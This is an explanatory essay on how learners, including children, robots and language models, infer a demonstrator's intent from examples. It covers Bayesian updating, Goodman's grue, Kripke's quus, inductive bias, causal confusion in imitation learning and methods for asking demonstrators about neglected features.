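# When Demonstrations Make Intent Clear and When They Mislead

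## Demonstrations, learners and intent

A demonstration is a performance or worked example from which a learner is supposed to learn a task, a rule or a goal. A cook gives a demonstration by folding one dumpling while an apprentice watches, and a programmer gives one by showing a language model two solved cases before asking it to solve a third. The demonstrator is the person or system that produces the demonstration, whether or not the purpose is to teach. The demonstrator's intent is what they want the learner to do in new cases, as distinct from what happened in the cases shown.

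Even in a simple demonstration, what the demonstrator did, what that achieved and what the demonstrator intended can differ. Suppose a woman grips the lid of a jar with a tea towel, twists hard and gives up with the lid still on. A learner could take away the action (twisting the lid with a towel), the result (the jar is still closed) or the intention (to open the jar).

Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, describes three ways in which a young child can learn from watching someone. The child may mimic the bodily movements without attending to their goal, as infants do when they copy an adult sticking out their tongue. The child may notice only the result, such as an open jar, and try to achieve it their own way, which psychologists call emulation. Or the child may attend to both the action and its goal and learn the intended action as a whole. After watching someone unscrew a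 jar, children who learn in any of these ways may look equally competent if the next jar is just like the first and opens easily. If the next jar has a clip instead of a screw top, the child who only mimics the movements will be stuck.

### Four kinds of learner

A child watching an adult can draw on the adult's behavior and on what the child already knows about people and objects. The adult may not know that anyone is watching, or may be deliberately teaching. In Tomasello's account, teaching shifts the child's task from learning what the adult intends to do to learning what the adult intends the child to learn.

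*Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) divides learning from demonstrations into two phases, gathering examples and deriving a policy the robot can execute. A policy is a rule that picks a movement for each situation. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot records the motion with its joint sensors. This needs no equipment beyond the robot, as *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) points out, though moving a large or heavy arm is hard physical work. The person can also steer the robot remotely with a joystick or similar device (teleoperation), or do the task in front of cameras or motion sensors (passive observation). With cameras, engineers must translate the person's movements into ones the robot can make. Kinesthetic teaching accounts for 41 percent of reported methods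 in assembly work, according to *ATG-MoE* (2026). It records joint positions precisely, but the record doesn't show whether the person cared about the arm's path or only about the result, for example getting a peg into a hole.

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it can learn from examples in two ways. In-context examples are part of the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and they guide the answer without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a chosen set of examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

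Researchers still only partly understand how a model can learn from a prompt. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, inside one standard building block of these models, examples in the prompt have the same effect as a small adjustment to some of the weights. The adjustment is only implicit, so a new prompt without the examples starts from the original model.

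A model that answers correctly after a few examples may have found the rule, or may have copied the example most like the question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which following the rule and copying give different answers. In one prompt they defined invented word endings: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one, "-nak" for many. They showed three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asked for "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 openly released models, six strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the rule, and three fell between. Size did not explain the split, since a Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion followed the rule.

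*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) explains that in fine-tuning, a model receives the first words of a text and predicts the next one, and after each example the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction more likely. If a company fine-tunes a model on transcripts of its best support staff, the model becomes more likely to write what those people wrote, including both their useful questions and their stock apologies. The procedure doesn't label which parts serve the staff's aims and which are only habit. If the model learns something about those aims, it does so because this helps to predict their words.

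A model can generalize differently from the same material depending on whether it sees that material in the prompt or in fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name first, and then asked for the name given the description. The model scored near the maximum when all the descriptions were in the prompt, but near zero after plain fine-tuning on them. Prompting is not better in general, though. Ghosh and colleagues trained 18 models on artificial grammars and found that fine-tuning mostly did better than prompting on new strings from the grammar it had covered, while the two did equally well on strings from other grammars.

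### Three invoices

A software assistant watches an office worker put three invoices in a folder called Review. All three come from overseas suppliers, are for more than $1,000, and arrived as PDFs. The assistant will take over the filing tomorrow.

The assistant can see that the worker moved three files and that they are now in Review. It still needs to work out the rule the worker had in mind, and each candidate rule is a hypothesis. If only origin, size and format matter, and each has two possible values, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of invoice. All three invoices the worker filed were of the same kind. Here are some rules that would have produced exactly what the assistant saw, with what each implies for a hypothetical new invoice, a PDF for $5,000 from a domestic supplier.

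| Rule: put in Review... | Kinds covered, of 8 | The $5,000 domestic PDF |
|---|---|---|
| every overseas invoice | 4 | leave out |
| every invoice over $1,000 | 4 | put in |
| every PDF | 4 | put in |
| overseas invoices over $1,000 | 2 | leave out |
| overseas PDFs over $1,000 | 1 | leave out |
| anything overseas or over $1,000 | 6 | put in |
| every invoice | 8 | put in |

The list could go on even without new features, and adding them makes it longer. For example, the worker may be collecting invoices from new suppliers, or whatever came in before lunch.

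This problem arose in SmallStar, a simulation of the Xerox Star office computer that Daniel Halbert built between 1980 and 1984. It could record a user's actions and replay them as a program. In *SmallStar*, Halbert describes a user who sees three files, A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, then selects the first and last and deletes them. The user may have wanted to delete every file ending in .BAS, only the .BAS files that begin with A, or every file that begins with A. The choice took place "in the user's head", Halbert writes, so the recording holds only its outcome. In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a survey of such programming-by-demonstration software, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby state the general requirement that whenever a user selects an object, the system must work out why the user chose that one. The reason may combine several features, as in their example of all New England customers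 with small orders.

SmallStar always recorded the object's name by default and let the user open a form to replace it with another description, such as "the first document in the folder". Halbert chose this design over having the computer guess. In trials, users found the forms easy to understand, but they had to notice when the default was wrong.

Much more capable software now guesses what users intend, and the advice to users is familiar. OpenAI added a recording feature to its Codex agent on 18 June 2026, according to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026), and Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported a similar one for Anthropic's Claude a month later. In both, a person performs a task on screen and the agent drafts a "skill", a set of written instructions for repeating it. OpenAI's user guide, *Record & Replay*, tells people to state their goal and which inputs might vary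 before they start, and to add any "hidden preferences" afterwards. Anthropic's guide, *How to create custom skills*, suggests talking while recording, because the screen alone cannot show why someone skips a step or picks one option over another.

Recordings do help models perform tasks that people have demonstrated. *Work2Skill* (2026) collected 350 demonstrations of desktop tasks and had an agent turn each into a skill, telling it to keep the workflow's rules and generalize details specific to the recorded case. Across four models, adding the skill text to the prompt raised average scores by about 5 to 11 points out of 100 on one set of tasks and 3 to 8 on another. Because people had already demonstrated these tasks, the gains are better evidence that a recording conveys a procedure than that it conveys a rule for new cases.

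### Weighing the candidates

An assistant with any knowledge of offices will find some of the seven rules in the table more plausible than others. Companies have reasons to check foreign invoices (tax, currency) and large ones (approval limits), but few have a reason to check PDFs. A learner's prior is how plausible it finds each hypothesis before seeing any examples.

Bayes' rule describes how to combine the prior with what the examples show. In words: take each hypothesis, start from how plausible it was beforehand, and multiply by how probable the example would be if that hypothesis were true. Hypotheses that made the example likely gain ground, and hypotheses that made it unlikely lose it. As a formula, with $h$ for a hypothesis and $e$ for the example:

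$$P(h \mid e) \;\propto\; P(h) \times P(e \mid h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the likelihood $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability of the example under the hypothesis, and the posterior $P(h \mid e)$ is the belief after the example. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant is considering two hypotheses about the Review folder and, for the moment, rules out all others. Under "overseas", the worker files every overseas invoice there. Under "spot checks", the worker files a random half of all incoming invoices there. The assistant knows that spot checks are common in this firm, so it starts with a probability of 20 percent on "overseas" and 80 percent on "spot checks". The first invoice is from overseas, and the worker files it in the folder. The likelihood of the worker filing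 this invoice there is 1 under "overseas" and 1/2 under "spot checks".

The products are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives 1/3 for "overseas" and 2/3 for "spot checks". The same step is repeated for the second invoice, with these posteriors as the priors.

| Overseas invoices seen, all filed | "Every overseas invoice" | "Spot checks" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
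| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |

Three examples have shifted the odds on "overseas" from four to one against to two to one in favor. If the prior odds had been lower, it would have taken more examples to get there.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same step-by-step rule for an assistant that watches a user choose flights. The task comes from Qiu and colleagues, who used it to measure how far real learners depart from the rule. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly recommended the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Human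 participants, tested on a smaller set of users, went from 39 to 47 percent. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, stayed at 37 percent, barely above chance.

Fine-tuning changed that. When Qiu and colleagues trained the model on transcripts of an assistant that always named the right flight, it reached 61 percent after five rounds. When they trained it on transcripts of the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses, it reached 76 percent. The model may have learned less from the first set because an assistant that already knows the answer never shows what to do when unsure.

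Bayes' rule can only separate hypotheses that give the examples different probabilities. In the folder example, "every overseas invoice" and "every invoice over $1,000" both made all three filings certain, so both likelihoods are 1 each time and the odds between the hypotheses stay the same. If the assistant started with odds of two to one in favor of "overseas", filing a hundred more overseas PDF invoices over $1,000 in Review would not change them. A single overseas invoice for $400, filed in Review, would rule out "over $1,000".

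## Why any set of examples fits many rules

A $400 overseas PDF in Review rules out "every invoice over $1,000", but "every overseas invoice" and "every PDF" both still fit the examples. More than one rule will fit as long as some kinds of invoice haven't come up. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses and so doesn't settle which is true.

1. A demonstration covers a limited number of cases, and the learner will meet others.
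2. A rule gives an answer for every case, seen or unseen.
3. Take any rule that fits the examples and reverse its answer for one unseen case. The result is a different rule that fits the examples equally well.
4. A learner whose only test is whether a rule fits the examples has no grounds for choosing between the two.
5. So for that learner, the examples leave the answer open in every unseen case.

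The argument doesn't apply to a demonstration that covers every case, such as showing someone both positions of a light switch. Otherwise it is hard to fault. Reversing a single answer can produce an odd rule, such as "every overseas invoice except those from Peru", but companies do have rules like that. Learning from examples is still possible, because a learner may have other tests besides fit, but the examples alone can't determine which rule is right.

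The steps assume the worker makes no mistakes. If the worker might make one, even a rule that conflicts with an example could be right. The same reasoning applies to a learner inferring the worker's goal, since several goals can explain the same behavior.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He wanted to know why some observations support a general claim and others don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are. Both inferences generalize from one instance, so their form can't explain why only the copper instance supports its generalization.

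Goodman invented the word "grue" to sharpen the puzzle. Its definition depends on a future time *t*, such as the end of 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. No stone has to change color to be grue.

Suppose a gemologist examined 500 emeralds before *t*, and all of them were green. All 500 are therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they give conflicting predictions for an emerald first examined in 2031, which would be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

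An office version would be the rule "every overseas invoice until the end of December, and every domestic one after that". If "every overseas invoice" fits everything the assistant sees this year, this rule does too.

Goodman's own solution was that people prefer words with a longer record of use in predictions. They have used "green" to generalize many times and "grue" hardly ever, so they choose "green", which is better "entrenched", in Goodman's term. This describes how people choose between the two hypotheses but gives no independent proof that they choose correctly, and Goodman thought nobody could supply one.

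### Plus and quus

The gemologist can wait until 2031 and check, but waiting is less help to a learner who wants to know what a teacher meant.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write number series in response to orders such as "+2". The teacher has tested the pupil on numbers up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers, "But I went on in the same way." This pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000. Repeating the old examples would not help, because they fit the pupil's rule too.

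The teacher will insist that the pupil was meant to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. Nobody thinks of all these steps when giving the order. The teacher can still claim to have already known that 1002 came next, but Wittgenstein takes this to mean something like "If anyone had asked, I would have said 1002."

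Saul Kripke built a more radical challenge out of this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "+" this person has always meant a different operation, quus, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines like this:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

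Now the person has to work out 68 + 57. Every sum they have ever done fits both plus and quus, but the answer that fits their past meaning is 125 if they meant plus and 5 if they meant quus.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behavior, then asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant plus. The problem is therefore not poor evidence. Pointing to a general instruction they learned as a child doesn't help, since the sceptic can ask what they meant by its words. If they point instead to the answers they would give if asked, the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers too big for anyone to add.

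Goodman's riddle is about prediction. The next emerald has a color whatever anyone thinks, but the learner can't tell what it is from past emeralds. Kripke's case is a problem for the teacher too, who has worked through only finitely many sums and so has no more examples to consult than a pupil who watched them all. When the teacher later says which rule they meant, they may also be making a new decision rather than reporting what they meant before.

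Similarly, suppose the office worker has been filing overseas invoices in Review, and an invoice arrives from the domestic branch of a foreign company. The worker may never have considered such a case. If the assistant asks where to file it, the worker may well decide on the spot.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by a word, which Kripke himself calls "insane and intolerable". A learner needs much less than the sceptic demands. If the worker would reliably say "leave that one out", the assistant can aim for that answer, whether or not philosophers agree that the worker's meaning consists of such inclinations. If the worker has no settled inclination either way, there may be no right answer until the worker decides.

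### Counting the rules

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by counting. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) argued that a program cannot generalize without some bias. He defined a bias, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than "strict consistency with the instances".

A rule for the Review folder either includes or excludes each of the eight kinds of invoice, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The worker's first three invoices are all of one kind, so they show only whether that kind belongs in the folder, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

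Suppose the worker gives a better demonstration and shows the correct treatment of three different kinds:

| Kind of invoice | Worker's choice |
|---|---|
| overseas, over $1,000, PDF | put in |
| overseas, $1,000 or less, PDF | put in |
| domestic, over $1,000, PDF | leave out |

Five kinds are still unseen, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the examples. Of these, 16 put a small domestic PDF in Review and 16 leave it out, because for each rule that includes it, there is another that differs only on that point. The assistant therefore can't tell from the examples what to do with such a file. The rules split the same way on each of the other four unseen kinds. Even if the worker went through seven of the eight kinds, two rules would remain, one that puts the eighth kind in Review and one that leaves it out.

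An assistant with no preference among the 256 rules gives each the same prior probability. By Bayes' rule, each of the 32 rules that remain after the three labels has a probability of 1/32. Sixteen of them put a small domestic PDF in Review, so the probability that it belongs there is one half, the same as before the demonstration.

An equal prior on every rule amounts to believing that the worker tossed a separate coin for each kind of invoice. Few offices work like that, but if one did, how it handled one kind of invoice would be no guide to how it handled another.

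Describing the invoices in more detail greatly increases the number of possible rules. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 kinds of invoice and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits.

### Breaking the tie

One way to reduce this ambiguity is to consider fewer rules. Suppose the assistant considers only rules that join required features with "and", such as "overseas and PDF". For each of the three features, a rule can require one value, require the other or ignore the feature, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such rules (including "every invoice", which ignores all three).

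Only two of the 27 rules fit the worker's three choices: "every overseas invoice" and "every overseas PDF". Both exclude all domestic invoices, so the same labels that gave the unrestricted assistant no information about the five unseen kinds now settle three of them. The two kinds of overseas invoice in other formats remain undecided.

The risk is that the worker's rule isn't on the list. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, point out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts can't learn a concept that the language can't express. Suppose the worker actually wants "anything overseas or over $1,000". All three kinds in the table would then go in Review. The only "and" rules that fit are "every PDF" and "every invoice". Both wrongly put a small domestic PDF in Review, and the assistant would confidently make the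 same mistake. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed letting a program extend its language when the language can't express a concept.

A weaker bias keeps all 256 rules but gives some a higher prior. If the assistant initially treats "every overseas invoice" as ten times as plausible as "every overseas invoice and every small domestic PDF", the odds stay at ten to one after the three labels in the table, because both rules fit them. Of the two, the assistant will favor the rule that leaves out small domestic PDFs, but one clear example that includes such a PDF can still reverse that preference.

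Such preferences might come from some categories being more natural than others. The philosopher David Lewis held this view in a passage that Speaks (2008) reproduces in *Some more proposed solutions to the skeptical paradox*. For Lewis, every case of adding resembles every other, while "quadding" means doing one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones, which makes it "worse by a disjunction". Someone can intend quus, for example by deciding to start using it to tease philosophers, but this takes a special effort. Without a sign of that effort, addition is the default interpretation. Speaks asks whether there is a clear sense in which addition is more natural, and whether red is more natural than a very slightly different color.

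That doubt matters more for demonstrations than for philosophy. A preference for natural categories rules out grue and quus, but people rarely misunderstand each other over rules like those. The assistant has to choose among "overseas", "over $1,000" and "PDF", which are all natural, so the preference doesn't settle the choice. Shared background helps more, because someone who knows why companies review invoices will expect the supplier's country to matter more than the file format.

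### Simplicity and vocabulary

The usual advice in science is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, but Goodman showed that which hypothesis looks simplest depends on the words one starts with. "Green" looks simpler than "grue" because its definition doesn't mention a date. Let "bleen", the reverse of "grue", mean blue if someone examines the thing before *t* and green otherwise. For a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition needs a date, because a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

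The same trick works without dates. We can call an invoice "matched" if it is overseas and over $1,000, or domestic and $1,000 or less.

| Invoice | Overseas? | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| overseas, over $1,000 | yes | yes |
| overseas, $1,000 or less | yes | no |
| domestic, over $1,000 | no | no |
| domestic, $1,000 or less | no | yes |

An assistant that thinks in terms of origin and size needs a long phrase to define "matched", and one that thinks in terms of "matched" and size needs an equally long phrase to define "overseas" (matched and over $1,000, or unmatched and $1,000 or less). Suppose both see the worker file a large overseas invoice and leave out a large domestic one, and each picks the shortest rule about origin or matching that fits what it saw. The first will file overseas invoices and the second will file matched ones, so they will disagree about every small invoice.

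The choice of language matters only up to a limit. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest program for a rule in one is at most a fixed number of symbols longer than in the other, because a translator between them has a fixed length. But a translator can be far longer than the phrases that separate "overseas" from "matched", so with only a few examples, the language can still determine which rule is chosen.

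How easily people learn something also seems to depend on the building blocks their minds have available. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues for this from results on perception, learning and reasoning, and concludes that formal complexity is generally unrelated to ease of learning. A robot that prefers short rules will therefore share its teacher's idea of simplicity only if its building blocks are similar.

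Kripke also objected that simplicity can help someone guess what a person meant, but can't be the fact that makes the guess right. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout on Kripke, uses a comparison with physics to explain why simplicity therefore doesn't answer the sceptic. A physicist may believe in electrons because they give the simplest explanation of what instruments show, but a being that could see electrons directly wouldn't need that argument. The objection is fair against a theory of meaning, but it isn't a problem for a learner, who needs a good way of guessing.

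### Why people usually understand each other

In ordinary life, a few examples are often enough to convey a rule. Nearly everyone who learns "+2" writes 1002 after 1000. If pupils picked at random among all the rules that fit, hardly any two would continue the series the same way, so their agreement is good evidence that people bring very similar expectations to the examples.

The pupil who writes 1004 has seen the same examples as everyone else. The language models that Yang and colleagues tested also had identical prompts, yet some copied the nearest example and others followed the rule. When learners give different answers after seeing identical examples, the difference must come from the learners, so a correct answer doesn't show that the examples were enough to identify the rule.

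In the invoice example, picking out one rule from 256 takes eight yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of invoice, and the worker's demonstration provided three. An assistant that names the exact rule has filled in the other five from its own expectations. The examples are still necessary, because a pupil can't work out from shared expectations alone whether today's lesson is adding 2 or adding 3.

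Wittgenstein would have disliked this talk of guessing. When an imagined critic says that the pupil has to guess the teacher's intention, he replies, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." He thinks there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", which people acquire through training and shared customs. This better matches how following a rule feels, since most people write 1002 without weighing up alternatives. But the examples don't contain the training or customs either, so a learner with a different history, human or machine, has to get the equivalent from somewhere else.

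People may also agree less than they think, because many misunderstandings are never noticed. Wittgenstein's pupil passed every test up to 1000. Someone who meant quus could give correct answers all their life if they never had to add a number larger than 56.

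## Which features of a demonstration matter

The three invoices that the office worker filed in Review were all overseas, all over $1,000 and all PDFs, but the worker may have cared about only some of these features. A feature is essential if the demonstrator would reject the result of changing it while keeping the others the same. Otherwise, it is incidental.

Suppose one of the invoices had arrived as a photo instead of a PDF. If the worker would still want it in Review, the file format is incidental. But if the worker would no longer want it there had it come from a domestic supplier, the supplier's location is essential.

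This test defines the right answer, but a learner usually can't run it just by watching, because it depends on cases the demonstration doesn't contain.

### Burners, roads and soy sauce

A cook makes an omelette on the left burner every morning. The cook would probably not object to an omelette made on the right burner, so the burner is incidental even though it has never varied.

Now suppose the left burner is hotter, so an omelette from the right one comes out pale and the cook sends it back. Moving the pan has changed the heat as well as the burner. If someone turns up the right burner until it is just as hot, the cook has no complaint, so the heat is essential and the burner is still incidental. An apprentice who hasn't noticed the difference in heat should use the left burner anyway, because in this kitchen it reliably gives the right temperature.

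Some features are essential only by convention. A driving instructor in France keeps to the right, though the left would work just as well if everyone used it. If a pupil moves to the left while everyone else keeps right, the instructor will grab the wheel, so the side of the road is essential by this test. But if the whole country changed sides, as Sweden did in 1967, the instructor would want the pupil to change too. To drive in Britain, a pupil needs to have learned "keep to the same side as everyone else" rather than just "keep right".

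Changing one feature at a time can also mislead a learner about which features matter. A soup with salt and soy sauce may taste fine if the cook leaves out one of them but bland if the cook leaves out both. Each ingredient seems incidental when tested alone, so the learner also has to ask about leaving out both.

### Guessing from what varies

A learner who can't ask can compare several demonstrations. The usual assumption is that whatever stays constant matters and whatever varies doesn't. Here are three omelettes by the same cook:

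| Feature | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | The learner's guess | The cook's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | low | low | low | matters | matters |
| eggs | brown | white | brown | doesn't matter | doesn't matter |
| burner | left | left | left | matters | doesn't matter |
| salt | a pinch | too much | none | doesn't matter | matters |

The guess is right for the heat and the eggs but wrong for the burner, which the cook kept the same out of habit, and for the salt, which varied because the cook was busy watching the pan.

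A feature can stay constant over a few demonstrations by chance. If a cook chose between two burners at random, three omelettes would all end up on the same burner one time in four. In a kitchen with 20 unimportant features like this, about five would stay constant over three demonstrations. Over ten demonstrations, the expected number falls to 0.04. But more demonstrations don't help if the feature stays constant out of habit, and they help little if one value is very common. If 95 percent of a company's invoices are PDFs, three in a row will all be PDFs 86 percent of the time.

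Language models can also pick up on features that examples share by accident. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), researchers gave models five worked multiple-choice questions about computer science before each new one, and rearranged the options so that the correct answer in the examples was always the same letter. This significantly shifted the scores of smaller models and also affected larger ones.

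### The brake light

When a demonstrator acts at some times and not at others, the learner can look for features that change along with the action. But the learner may mistake something that merely accompanies the action for the reason behind it, an error researchers call causal confusion.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car trained by behavioral cloning, in which a system learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, with no model of the goal. One version receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light reliably predicts braking in the recordings, so the system learns to brake when the light is on. When the system drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. A second version, with the dashboard hidden, has to learn to brake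 in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues trained systems on the same demonstrations of three Atari games, with and without a small number on the screen showing the player's previous action. In Pong, the systems trained with the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better, even on recordings held back from training, but scored worse when they played the game.

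The same pattern had already appeared in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Systems learned to drive in a realistic video game, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
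| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The system with more information predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse, so testing it on more recordings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy close to the counterfactual test. They trained a single network that could act on any subset of the *n* features, which gave 2ⁿ candidate explanations of what the demonstrator was responding to. They narrowed these down either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagreed most, or by running the network on different candidates and seeing which scored well. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the right features. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

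Those were small problems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) pointed out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading feature to simplified environments by hand, and addressed one common problem instead, the learner's tendency to repeat the previous action. Real camera images also contain too many features to search every subset. In the robot system of *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), an image becomes 153,600 numbers, which gives 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ subsets, so the system learns which features to use during training. Another source of evidence is where the demonstrator looked. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of people's gaze during the demonstration to guide training, which makes sense if a driver looks at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard before braking.

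Causal confusion remains a problem even in large pretrained robot models, which *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes as still sensitive to irrelevant things in view. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a new case while training a small network to correct a large robot model, using moments when a human operator took over. If the small network also received the large model's intended action, it could best fit the data by canceling that action and relearning the whole task, which a small network can't do from a few examples. They therefore withheld that input. With two hours of human data, the resulting system raised success at plugging in a connector from 10 to 53 percent.

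Guo and colleagues note that one earlier paper instead attributed such failures to feedback, in which a learner's own mistakes take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. The two explanations overlap, since the brake light becomes misleading only once the learner is driving. Asking the expert about the situations the learner gets into is a well-known remedy that helps under either explanation, but it takes a lot of the expert's time.

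### Asking about neglected features

The opposite mistake is to ignore an important feature because the demonstrator handled it inconsistently. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The robot infers that the distance doesn't matter, and later carries coffee right past the laptop.

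Their model of the demonstrator shows why the recordings can't settle this. The probability that a person demonstrates a path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ (such as distance from the laptop) along the path, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the paths. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it, and the demonstrations look the same either way.

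Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, gets the missing information from the person:

1. If there are many objects around, a language model reads a description of the task and removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursued the feature while others ignored it. This shows what counts as a lot of variation for that feature. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. With four features, there are 16 possible sets.
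4. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.
5. It learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but weights them differently. For the distance to the laptop, the new ones count heavily and the old ones count little. For the other features, it is the other way round.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. It then received up to five more demonstrations. The robot did better when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones, and it came close to how well it could do if it knew the neglected features in advance. When the neglected feature was height, there was less room for improvement, because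 paths that satisfied the other three goals already scored well.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm. Everyone heard all four goals beforehand. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: without comment, after showing the path it currently thought best, or after naming the neglected feature. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could detect which one was neglected. Naming the feature improved the robot's choice of paths by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best. The other two requests made its choice slightly worse, by 0.018 without comment and 0.016 after showing a path.

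The small gain depended on the weighting in step 5. Without it, naming the feature also made the robot worse, by 0.017. The likely reason is that people who heard about the laptop became less careful about the other features, which then varied more in their new demonstrations. A robot that weighted all demonstrations equally would conclude that those features had become less important. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. But only a robot that has named a feature has good reason to assume that the person was attending to it.

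The method does not account for accidental constants. It treats low variation in a feature as a sign that the demonstrator cared about it, so a robot using the method would never ask the cook about the left burner.

### Marking what is irrelevant

A person can also state at the start what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a short written instruction to do this. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of a goal, from behavior. In the paper, a robot arm delivers a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment: 12 for the position and rotation of the arm's gripper, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

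Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model, GPT-4o, should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. The robot then learns a reward function $r$ that has to explain the demonstrations while keeping this penalty small:

$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

The mark $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, $s$ is a moment in the demonstration, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same moment with random noise added to number $j$ alone. Training thus changes one feature at a time and penalizes any change in the score if that feature is marked irrelevant. This amounts to the counterfactual test, with the language model's mark replacing the demonstrator's verdict.

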